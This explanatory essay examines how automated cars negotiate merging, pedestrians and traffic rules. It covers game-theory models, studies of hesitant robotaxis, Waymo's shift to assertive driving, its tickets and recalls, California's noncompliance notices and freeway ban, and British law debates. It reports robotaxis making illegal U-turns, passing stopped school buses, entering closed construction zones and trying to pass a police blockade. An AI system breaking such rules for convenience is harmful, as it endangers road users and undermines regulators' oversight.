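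In this game, the lane driver's best choice depends heavily on how sure he is that the merging driver will give way. If the merging driver barges in with probability q, the lane driver can expect to lose 1,000q seconds by keeping going and 3q + 5(1 − q) seconds by yielding. The two are equal when q is about 0.5%, so he should keep going only if he is at least 99.5% sure that the merging driver will give way. Most human drivers on a slip road aren't that predictable, so lane drivers often let them in.

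### A car known always to yield

An automated car that always yields gives up this protection. In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a model of how such cars would affect pedestrians. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises the model.

On most streets today, he argues, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose stepping out would save a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian counts being hit as a loss of a million seconds (a low figure, less than twelve days). Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below one in 100,000. The pedestrian can't be that sure of an unknown driver, but might be that sure of an automated car, which has no driver to be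 drunk or distracted and is programmed to stop if it has room to brake. In the model, pedestrians therefore yield to human drivers but go ahead of automated cars.

Cyclists gain in the same way, and so do other cars, including automated ones that cut in front of each other. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball, who wrote that for a passenger it would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

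The logic is sound, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. In 2009, drivers who edged forward got through ahead of Google's car, which fits the argument. The New York Times article gives another example in Bill Windsor, a safety expert at an insurance company, whose new Volvo had adaptive cruise control. The system kept what it treated as a safe distance from the car ahead, and drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the space. But they may not have known or cared that software was keeping it open, since people will move into any large gap in busy traffic.

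However, researchers who studied videos of automated cars described a family on an American street who waved one on rather than walking out in front of it, and had to jump back when it started moving. The family clearly didn't regard the car as certain to yield.

People also have to recognise a self-driving car before they can exploit it, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes from Millard-Ball's paper. Waymo's robotaxis are recognisable by their conspicuous sensors, but a Tesla on FSD looks like any other Tesla. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* adds that stepping in front of a cautious car breaks a social rule, and that people may hold back because of what bystanders expect or because the police might act. Similarly, most people don't push to the front of a queue, even when they could do it without being hurt.

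Automated driving software does not always yield either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tests software that was trained by practising among copies of itself, with no reward for how it treated pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of 64 simulated scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, so pedestrians could not safely rely on it to stop. When the pedestrian was already moving, it yielded in 85% of scenes, mostly by driving over the crosswalk behind them.

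When the university profiled Millard-Ball in *driving change*, he had not tried stepping in front of an automated car himself. He said he wanted to, but always saw them "a bit too late".

A developer can't fix the problem by having the car sometimes hit people, but a merging car only needs other drivers to expect that it will take a gap when the gap is big enough. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that accelerates early on the slip road and watches how drivers in the main lane respond, much as a driver might inch forward at a four-way stop. In one simulation, it then merged ahead of a cautious driver further back rather than an aggressive one. When all the drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could join the road.

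Donald Norman, who directed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego, told the New York Times that automated cars had to learn to be "aggressive in the right amount". He added that the right amount depends on the culture.

### Weighing another driver's time

Drivers don't only look after themselves. Many slow down to let a stranger in when they could easily have kept going. Schwarting and colleagues used a measure from social psychology, social value orientation (SVO), to put this into an automated car's calculations. It describes how much weight a person gives to another's reward compared with their own, as an angle φ:

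utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward

At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only his own reward. At 45° he is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally. At 90° he is altruistic and counts only the other driver's reward. At −45° he is competitive, so the other driver's loss adds to his own satisfaction.

If the merging driver will wait when he has to, yielding delays the lane driver in the table above by 3 seconds and saves the merging driver 6 seconds. The lane driver's utility is −3 cos(φ) for yielding and −6 sin(φ) for keeping going. Yielding is better when 6 sin(φ) > 3 cos(φ), which means that tan(φ) > 0.5 and φ is greater than about 27°.

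| φ | Utility of yielding | Utility of keeping going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | −2.1 | +4.2 | Keeps going |
| 0° (egoistic) | −3.0 | 0 | Keeps going |
| 20° | −2.8 | −2.1 | Keeps going |
| 45° (prosocial) | −2.1 | −4.2 | Yields |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0 | −6.0 | Yields |

The threshold depends on the ratio of the time the yielding driver loses to the time the merging driver saves. If yielding saved the merging driver only 3 seconds, φ would have to exceed 45°. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, or egoistic. If people drove the way they behave in those studies, roughly half would let this driver in.

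The two-driver formula leaves out the rest of the traffic. Suppose two cars are close behind the lane driver and each also loses 3 seconds when he slows down. The merging driver still saves 6 seconds, but the three cars in the lane lose 9 seconds in total. In this case, a car designed to be considerate to the merging driver would slow traffic overall. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models congestion at bottlenecks, accounts for this by weighing a car's own delay against the extra delay it causes to all the traffic.

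### Estimating a driver's orientation from the road

The automated car has to infer φ from how people drive. Schwarting and colleagues first used recordings of human driving to estimate what drivers value, such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars. The software then predicts the path a driver would take at each of several values of φ and compares these paths with what the driver does. If the car in the lane starts to drop back, the prosocial prediction fits better than the egoistic one, and the estimate of φ goes up. The automated car uses the new estimate to plan its own move.

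They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that kept to their lanes. Modelling drivers as players in a game, but assuming they were all egoistic, reduced the mean squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the single best-fitting angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

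The 25% reduction that people usually quote is in squared error, and it corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions. A little of the gain comes from the game-theoretic model rather than from social value orientation (SVO). The improvement is still real, but 92 merges on one American highway don't show how well the method works on other roads.

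They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane. Surely a better explanation is that people push when their lane is about to end, rather than that pushy people merge more often.

One of their own examples supports the second explanation. A driver in the main lane looks egoistic at first, more prosocial a few seconds later when he drops back to let the other car in, and egoistic again when he closes the gap. *SocialTraj* (2025) reports an even larger swing in a merge on Interstate 80, where the estimated angle of the car that gave way rose to about 135° and then fell to about 22°. At 135° the formula gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, which would mean he enjoys being delayed. Psychologists use SVO to describe fairly lasting differences between people, but here the angle mostly describes what a driver is doing at that moment. That may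 be enough for a car planning the next few seconds, but it is little evidence of what kind of person is driving.

Later work has both used and criticised the measure. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single scale confuses a reckless driver, who cares little about himself or anyone else, with a selfish one, who cares a lot about himself. It also points out that drivers usually can't know where other people are going or how urgently, so they can only be considerate about things they can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider it unfair to grade drivers as selfish or altruistic from their movements, since someone who cuts in may be in a real emergency. They propose counting how often a driver violates other people's right of way.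 A car could use that count without guessing at anyone's motives, but it would still need to know who had the right of way, which is often disputed in a merge.

Other researchers have used SVO to decide how the automated car should behave. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) proposes letting automated cars swap places in a strict first-come, first-served order at a junction. According to *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers have also applied SVO to encounters with pedestrians and to junctions without signals. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an automated car could be prosocial by default or become more competitive when it merges, as people do, but developers can't use the formula to choose between the two.

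### What the videos show

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how automated cars behave around people in real traffic. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in the cars.

The example of the family who waved the car on comes from this study. Two adults and two children were standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. As the car slowed, the adults waved for it to continue, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When they began to cross, it began to move, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

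In the merging game, this is a case where both sides yielded and then both went. People get out of this situation all the time because one of them moves slightly earlier and the other notices and stops. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users make and accept offers through the way they move. The family made an offer by waving, which the car seems not to have detected. The car also made an offer by stopping, but it started moving again just as the family accepted.

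Brown has since filmed automated cars in the United States, and he described their behaviour at four-way junctions in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). The cars drive up, stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again, so the other driver can't tell whether they are going. The problem is much the same as when Google's car got stuck seventeen years earlier, although these cars do try to take their turn.

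His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues in the same article that stopping isn't always the safe option, because appearing uncertain can create new problems. If people are making room for the vehicle, she says, it should accelerate quickly. That is good advice when the software interprets their behavior correctly, but if it mistakes someone stretching an arm for someone waving it on, accelerating quickly is much more dangerous than waiting.

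Indoor robots have similar trouble. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots among passengers at a large European airport. A robot that stops suddenly can make people nearby stop too, and then nobody knows whether to go or wait. A cleaning robot is very different from a car at a junction, but the comparison suggests that the difficulty lies more in coordinating movement with people than in traffic law.

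Videos like these can show step by step how an encounter goes wrong, but not how often it happens, because enthusiasts are more likely to upload a strange drive than a dull one. The 2023 study also used footage of software that companies have since replaced. Measuring the rate would require the companies' own records of how long their cars wait at junctions and how often they start and then stop again.

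### Whether hesitant cars are hit from behind more often

Early reports suggested that automated cars were often hit from behind. Fortune reported in September 2015 that Google's cars had been in 16 minor accidents, and that human drivers had rear-ended them in 12. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 Wired analysis, which found that the automated car was rear-ended in 57% of the Californian crashes it covered. A University of Michigan study, described by Insurance Journal, found that automated cars crashed twice as often as ordinary ones but were never at fault. It also found that another driver had usually hit them from behind at low speed.

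A high share of rear-end crashes doesn't mean a high rate of them. Suppose ordinary cars have ten crashes per million miles, three in which they are hit from behind and seven of other kinds. An automated car that avoids six of those seven, but is hit from behind just as often, will have four crashes, three of them rear-end. The share of rear-end crashes is then 75%, the same as Google's figure, compared with 30% for ordinary cars.

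The Michigan study did compare crash rates, which is more useful, but it had little data. Google's cars accounted for most of the accidents, with 17 minor crashes in 2 million miles, and chance could easily have made that count 10 or 25. California also required companies to report accidents involving driverless cars, whereas human drivers who bump at 4 mph often drive off without reporting it. The comparison is also old. Waymo has since reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, but this is the company's own figure and is weak evidence about slow bumps from behind.

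Abrupt braking could plausibly cause such crashes. Brandon Schoettle, one of the study's authors, told Insurance Journal that the cars reacted a little faster than people and caught the drivers behind off guard. Suppose a driver follows one second behind an automated car at 25 mph and takes one and a half seconds to react. If the automated car brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², and the driver then brakes just as hard, he will still hit it at about 20 mph. If it slows gently, at 3 m/s², he can stop in time. The driver is following too closely in both cases and would normally be at fault, but whether he crashes depends on how hard the automated car brakes.

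It is also hard to tell from a crash report whether the software hesitated. In August 2015, a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a car hit it from behind. The employee in the driver's seat had also pressed the brake. Google reported that the software on its own might have braked less hard and left more room for the car behind, but the company couldn't say whether that would have prevented the crash.

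Comparing one company's cars before and after they became less hesitant, on the same streets and under the same reporting rules, could provide better evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described Waymo's move towards a more assertive driving style. Researchers could make this comparison if Waymo published its rear-end crashes per mile for each software version.

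## Waymo's more assertive driving and tickets for driverless cars in California

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco used to drive extremely politely. If one reached a stop sign at the same moment as another driver, it waited, and it reliably let in people trying to get round a car turning left. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the cars had begun to drive more assertively. One driver said she followed two Waymos through a tunnel where she had never seen anyone switch lanes, and both cars changed lanes at the same time, in a zigzag.

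Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary" for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, said her Waymo once stood for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. If a Waymo blocks traffic for three minutes on a street that carries 600 cars an hour in that direction, about 30 cars will arrive behind it and lose a combined total of at least 45 minutes. A company with more than a thousand cars in the area could cause many such delays.

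Waymo also had a commercial reason to make its cars more assertive. Until recently, Jeffries wouldn't take a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, but now she does. When a car always yields, other drivers are more likely to go first, as in the merging game, and its passengers arrive late. Waymo would probably have wanted more assertive cars even if nobody behind them had minded waiting.

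### What Waymo confirms and what residents report

Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. He said Waymo designs its software to respect the rules of the road, but these rules "can even conflict with each other". He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line, where the ban on crossing the line conflicts with the duty not to obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck, as most people do.

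This explains only some of what people have seen. The table separates behaviour Waymo has acknowledged as intended from behaviour others report.

| Behaviour | Who reports it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo | Intended, because two rules conflict |
| Rolling through a stop sign | A resident, repeating a friend's account | It designs its cars to stop fully |
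| Making a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it | Two police officers | An operator apologised and promised to look into it |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley | No comment on specific incidents |
| Moving off while a pedestrian is still in the crosswalk | The pedestrian | No comment on specific incidents |

The truck is the only case in the table where two rules obviously conflict. A car doesn't have to roll through a stop sign or make an illegal U-turn to obey some other rule. If Waymo's cars do these things, the company either made a mistake or chose to let them break the law for convenience, and Ludwick's argument doesn't cover either case.

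The evidence for the rolling stop is weak. Cossette Drossler, who lives in Pacific Heights, heard from a friend that a Waymo had slowed at a junction without coming to a standstill. From the pavement, a car that stops for a fraction of a second can look as if it never stopped. But Waymo's statement describes what it designs its cars to do, and they may not always do it. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing its cars' lowest recorded speeds at stop signs.

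Drossler follows the informal norm of making rolling stops, though "only" when it's safe. She doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood, but she also doesn't entirely trust it to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

Bindley also describes a Waymo that set off from a multi-lane four-way stop alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers often do this, because the car beside them already blocks the cross traffic on that side. Google's 2009 car, by contrast, couldn't get through a four-way stop. Waymo's approach saves time without obviously endangering anyone, although the driver whose turn it was has to wait for two cars instead of one.

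### Pedestrians in the crosswalk

Marc Schreiber was crossing in front of a Waymo and was surprised when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. He guessed that Waymo had changed the programming to be more aggressive.

The car waited for Schreiber to get out of its way, and many human drivers set off at the same point. But keeping traffic moving is a much weaker reason for assertiveness here than behind a furniture van. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second covers the last six metres to the kerb in about five seconds, so waiting for Schreiber to reach it would delay the car by only a few seconds. Waiting would also give the software more time to react if he dropped his keys and turned back.

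Schreiber describes only one encounter, and he wasn't hurt. It still matters to the choice of driving style, because a pedestrian can't see whether the software is tracking him. Human drivers who set off early can at least make eye contact with the person in front of them.

### 8,309 parking tickets

San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines totaled $957,008. Waymo received 589 tickets in all of 2024.

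The fleet grew over the same period, so the totals overstate any change in the cars' behaviour. Waymo received 1.6 tickets a day in 2024, 11.4 in 2025 and about 21 in the first half of 2026, a thirteenfold rise. By September 2026 it had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. Growth alone could explain the rise if Waymo had averaged only about 90 cars there in 2024. Without a reliable fleet figure for 2024, it is impossible to say how much of the increase comes from more cars rather than busier cars, stricter wardens or a greater tendency to stop illegally.

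The largest group of tickets, 2,038, was for stopping in spaces that the city reserves for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others were for obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Herger objects to calling this illegal parking, because the cars mostly stop to let passengers in or out. The city doesn't allow taxis to do this at bus stops, in bike lanes or in front of driveways. He argues that on crowded streets it is nearly impossible to find a legal place close to the passenger.

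He has a point, and human taxi drivers face the same choice. A car that stops only in legal spaces may also annoy its passenger. Jeffries complained to Bindley that Waymos sometimes wait across the street from the address she gave. But stopping in a bike lane to shorten a passenger's walk makes cyclists, who don't benefit, swerve into traffic.

The locations also suggest that Waymo could avoid many of the tickets. Its cars received 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Pier 39, and 369 two blocks away at 150 Beach Street. These two addresses and a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District, where the cars received 288, account for about 15% of the total. A taxi driver might well stop using a kerb after a few tickets. Waymo can change the pick-up point for every car at once, so its repeated tickets at the same address are harder to excuse.

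Waymo's fines averaged about $115 a ticket in 2026, or roughly $2 a day for each of its cars in the Bay Area. Fines this small give the company little reason to change quickly. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo told Gazetteer SF, which obtained the figures, that it pays its tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its parking.

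### Passing stopped school buses

Other violations don't follow any informal norm. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several had passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some people do this too, but other drivers don't expect it and hardly anyone defends it. A robotaxi that stops for a school bus doesn't confuse or delay the driver behind it, who also has to stop.

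Waymo therefore had no reason to copy the behaviour, and these violations were presumably errors. Tesla's 2022 recall was different because it removed a feature that worked as its engineers intended. The more assertive style could still have contributed indirectly. A school bus at the kerb looks a little like a delivery truck, and software that now goes round stopped vehicles more readily needs to be very good at recognising the ones it must wait for. This is speculation, since a cautious car could make the same error.

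### What the crash figures show

Waymo's main evidence that its cars are safe is a comparison with human drivers. It covers 170.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to December 2025, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

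| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 666 | 122 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Injury crash at a junction, between vehicles | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 102 | 57 | 44% |

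By November 2026, Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes, and its figure for injury crashes was still 82%, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that NHTSA requires, and the company publishes a list of the reports it counted so that others can check. Its most debatable step is raising the human figure for injury crashes, on the grounds that people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the human total would be about 453 and the reduction 73%, which is still large. Chance has more effect on the number of serious crashes because it is small, but even if Waymo had had nine instead of three, the reduction would have been about three-quarters.

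The last row of the table bears on whether drivers hit hesitant cars from behind more often. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 15% for human drivers, mainly because Waymo has so few of the other kinds. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes is 44% lower, but other drivers may still hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit human drivers. A two-car crash of this kind has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers would have been in front in about half of the 102, or 51. If Waymo's cars almost never run into anyone, nearly all of their 57 were hits from behind.

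These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. They exclude freeways and are of little use for measuring minor rule-breaking, which usually injures nobody. Waymo's cars had one injury crash per 1.4 million miles. If they had also made an illegal U-turn every thousand miles, they would have made about 170,000 of them, and the crash figures would be the same as long as none of those turns hurt anyone. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind swerves into somebody else.

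The totals also don't show whether the more assertive style changed how safe the cars are, because they combine years of cautious driving with months of assertive driving. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling. The falling rate suggests that the new style hasn't done much harm, although Waymo made many other changes to its software over the same period. Raw counts are even less informative. Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo also has by far the largest robotaxi fleet.

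### The U-turn in San Bruno

Wardens could always give a Waymo a parking ticket, since parking tickets are issued to the vehicle. But for moving violations, such as running a red light, California police had to cite the driver.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for impaired drivers that night, and were talking about how Waymos had started to drive more like humans when they saw the car turn. A Waymo operator spoke to his partner through a speaker in the car. Smithmatungol told Bindley that the company was "really, really apologetic".

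The officers couldn't write a ticket because nobody was driving. In the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained that a moving violation goes on an individual's driving licence. The DMV licenses human drivers and issues the permits companies need to run driverless cars.

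### Assembly Bill 1777

A California bill to close this gap, Assembly Bill 1777, had become law in September 2024 but hadn't taken effect. It lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, had ridden in a driverless car and found it safe. He wanted the notices to give the DMV enough data to track the cars' safety and adjust permits when necessary, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024).

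Critics pointed out that the bill didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, as Land Line reported. The legislature left this to the DMV, which adopted detailed rules in April 2026. Since 1 July, the process has worked like this:

1. A police officer sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law and confirms that the automated system was driving.
2. The officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes where the company keeps the registration papers, or to an employee who comes to the scene. Otherwise, the officer sends it to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
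3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has marked it for priority review because the car seemed to put someone at risk of injury, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand video, sensor data and the braking and steering commands that the software gave.
5. The DMV decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix it, or the violations continue, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

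A company that misses the deadline for forwarding a notice can also lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). But the company can dispute the alleged violation, and under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe (quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*).

News reports often call these notices tickets, but the rules set no fine for them. Waymo pays about $115 for blocking a tour-bus space but nothing directly for a notice about running a red light. The notices are still stricter than the lack of a fine suggests. A fine is meant to make one driver more careful, whereas a notice about one Waymo may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software. The DMV can require the company to correct the fault, and Waymo could lose its whole California business if it doesn't.

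The threat of suspending a permit only works if the DMV is willing to act on it over ordinary violations. The department would probably not suspend a permit because a few cars changed lanes without signalling, and if nothing milder follows a notice, the company can tolerate receiving them regularly. Dave Cortese, a state senator who wants stricter oversight, thought the rules might not change much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, expected the rules to force companies to do better.

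There doesn't appear to be a public count of the notices that police have issued since July, or of the violations involved. A count would be useful, but it would depend on which violations officers choose to act on. Berkeley's police rarely cited anyone for a rolling stop in 1966, and officers who let people roll through stop signs may do the same for a Waymo. A low number of notices for stop signs could mean that the cars stop, or that officers don't report the ones that fail to.

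### The exception for safety

Under the current rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must also certify before its cars can carry the public that it has designed its system to respond to the road "in compliance with all provisions of the California Vehicle Code and local ordinances" that apply to driving. The rules allow an exception "when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users.

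The exception clearly covers a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child. It does not mention traffic flow, convenience or what other drivers expect. A Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to pass an unloading truck can't rely on it unless waiting behind the truck would be dangerous. Otherwise, the company would have to argue that the law itself allows or requires the car to go round, which is why Ludwick's claim about conflicting rules matters. The exception seems even less likely to cover the other behaviour residents complained about, since it's hard to see how an illegal U-turn would make anyone safer.

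Speeding is a harder case. A company that accepted Dolgov's argument for keeping up with traffic could try to justify exceeding the limit on a busy freeway under the exception. But it would need to show that speeding was "necessary" for safety, and the crash research is too uncertain to support that. Waymo has avoided having to make this argument by keeping to the limit.

The rule concerns how a company designs its system, so a single violation doesn't prove that the certificate was false. Repeated violations of the same kind would be stronger evidence, particularly if the company knew about them and didn't change the software. Notices could supply this evidence, because each one gives the DMV a dated record of a violation.

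### The order that took Waymo off the freeways

The DMV normally gives a company 30 days' written notice before restricting its permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose restrictions at once, for example on fleet size, operating hours or road types. The company can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

On 11 November the DMV used this power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the attempt to pass highway patrol cars came the next day, on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

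Waymo had already stopped its freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News report. The DMV acted when the cars entered construction zones again despite those corrections.

The department based its finding on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Copying human habits doesn't explain these incursions, since drivers don't customarily steer through closed lanes where people are working. It is less clear whether it explains the attempt to pass the patrol cars. Overtaking slow vehicles is normal on a freeway, and an assertive car might do it more readily, but most people recognise that they shouldn't overtake police who are holding back traffic. Waymo's software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, though the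 company hasn't published an explanation.

The order is strong evidence of what the DMV can do about a hazard to construction workers, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to rolling stops or double parking. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then, its cars can keep driving on city streets, where residents had noticed the more assertive style.

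## British and German law on when an automated vehicle may break a rule

California requires companies to design their cars to obey the vehicle code, except where breaking a rule makes people safer. The British government will judge in advance how likely a driverless vehicle is to break traffic law. In Germany, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must stop and ask a person what to do.

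### Three questions from the Law Commissions

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, opened a consultation on automated vehicles. In its announcement, the Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit "within tolerances", or edge through pedestrians.

The Commissions meant these as examples of a larger problem. FiveAI, a self-driving software company, had called for a "digital highway code", a complete set of machine-readable driving rules that would include exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. In their consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accepted that such a code might be desirable but thought it would be extremely difficult to write, because drivers and prosecutors apply many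 unwritten exceptions. They borrowed an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a park bans vehicles. An engineer asks for a definition of "vehicle", and a lawyer offers "any wheeled conveyance used to transport a person". The engineer concludes that the ban covers pushchairs, but the lawyer says it obviously does not.

The paper says a careful driver might mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle through, or to pass an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street. An English law of 1835 makes it an offence to drive wilfully on a footpath and has no explicit exceptions. A separate offence from 1988 has an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or a similar emergency. The Commissions wrote that, in practice, no prosecutor would bring a case under the 1835 law against a driver who swerved onto an apparently empty pavement to avoid a child. Failing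 to swerve could amount to careless or dangerous driving.

A developer has to decide in advance what every car will do, whereas prosecutors can excuse an individual driver after the event. Some developers wanted a car never to swerve if that meant breaking a rule. It would brake instead, and they argued that nobody would be liable because the car had followed all the rules. One stakeholder compared it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails to avoid a person on the track. The Commissions doubted that following the rules would always be enough, citing a United Nations resolution that automated systems should try to tolerate other people's errors. But they recognised that a swerving car might hit pedestrians it hadn't detected.

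In their 2019 analysis of the responses, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission counted 124 answers on mounting the pavement. Seventy (56%) expressly accepted it to let emergency vehicles pass, and 64 (52%) to avoid a collision. These figures count only express agreement, so the remaining respondents weren't necessarily opposed. Respondents chose to take part, and many represented companies or campaigns, so the percentages don't measure public opinion.

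Most supporters argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents had a good practical case against swerving onto the pavement at speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, expected that swerving would very rarely be the best response in a 30 mph area. It also warned that the car's sensors might not cover the pavement well enough and that mounting the kerb could make the car hard to control. Making room for an ambulance is easier to defend because the car can do it slowly. The bus and coach operators' association suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h. At that speed, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for software stops in less than a metre.

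Speed limits can also be hard to program. The consultation paper describes an American experiment in which a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour while a computer recorded the speed. The researchers gave the data to 52 programmers and concluded that even narrow, simple rules can be "troublingly indeterminate in practice". A programmer has to decide, for example, whether a car that reaches 30.4 mph for half a second on a slope has broken a 30 mph limit.

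When the Commissions referred to tolerances, they were asking whether software could use the margin that police allow human drivers. British police guidance has traditionally suggested penalties starting at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This margin allows for inaccurate speedometers and brief lapses. If a developer programmed its cars to use the whole margin, they would travel just under 35 mph whenever the road was clear and need almost 6 metres more to stop than at 30 mph.

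A car trying to edge through pedestrians faces the problem in Millard-Ball's model, where people walk in front of a car because they know it will stop. Outside a stadium after a match, such a car might not move for a long time. Creeping forward can clear a path, but only if people think the car might not stop. In *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, Norbury says the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road-safety charity, wanted automated vehicles to make pedestrians and cyclists feel safe as well as to comply with traffic law. It objected to passing them closely, at speed or with harsh braking except in an emergency, so a car meeting its standard could seldom edge through a crowd.

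The Commissions said all three questions "proved controversial", according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*. The carmakers' association, SMMT, pointed out that software that obeys the rules may conflict with the social norms of drivers who don't. It wanted developers and regulators to keep discussing these conflicts. British insurers wanted a single set of rules for people and software, to avoid confusing other road users.

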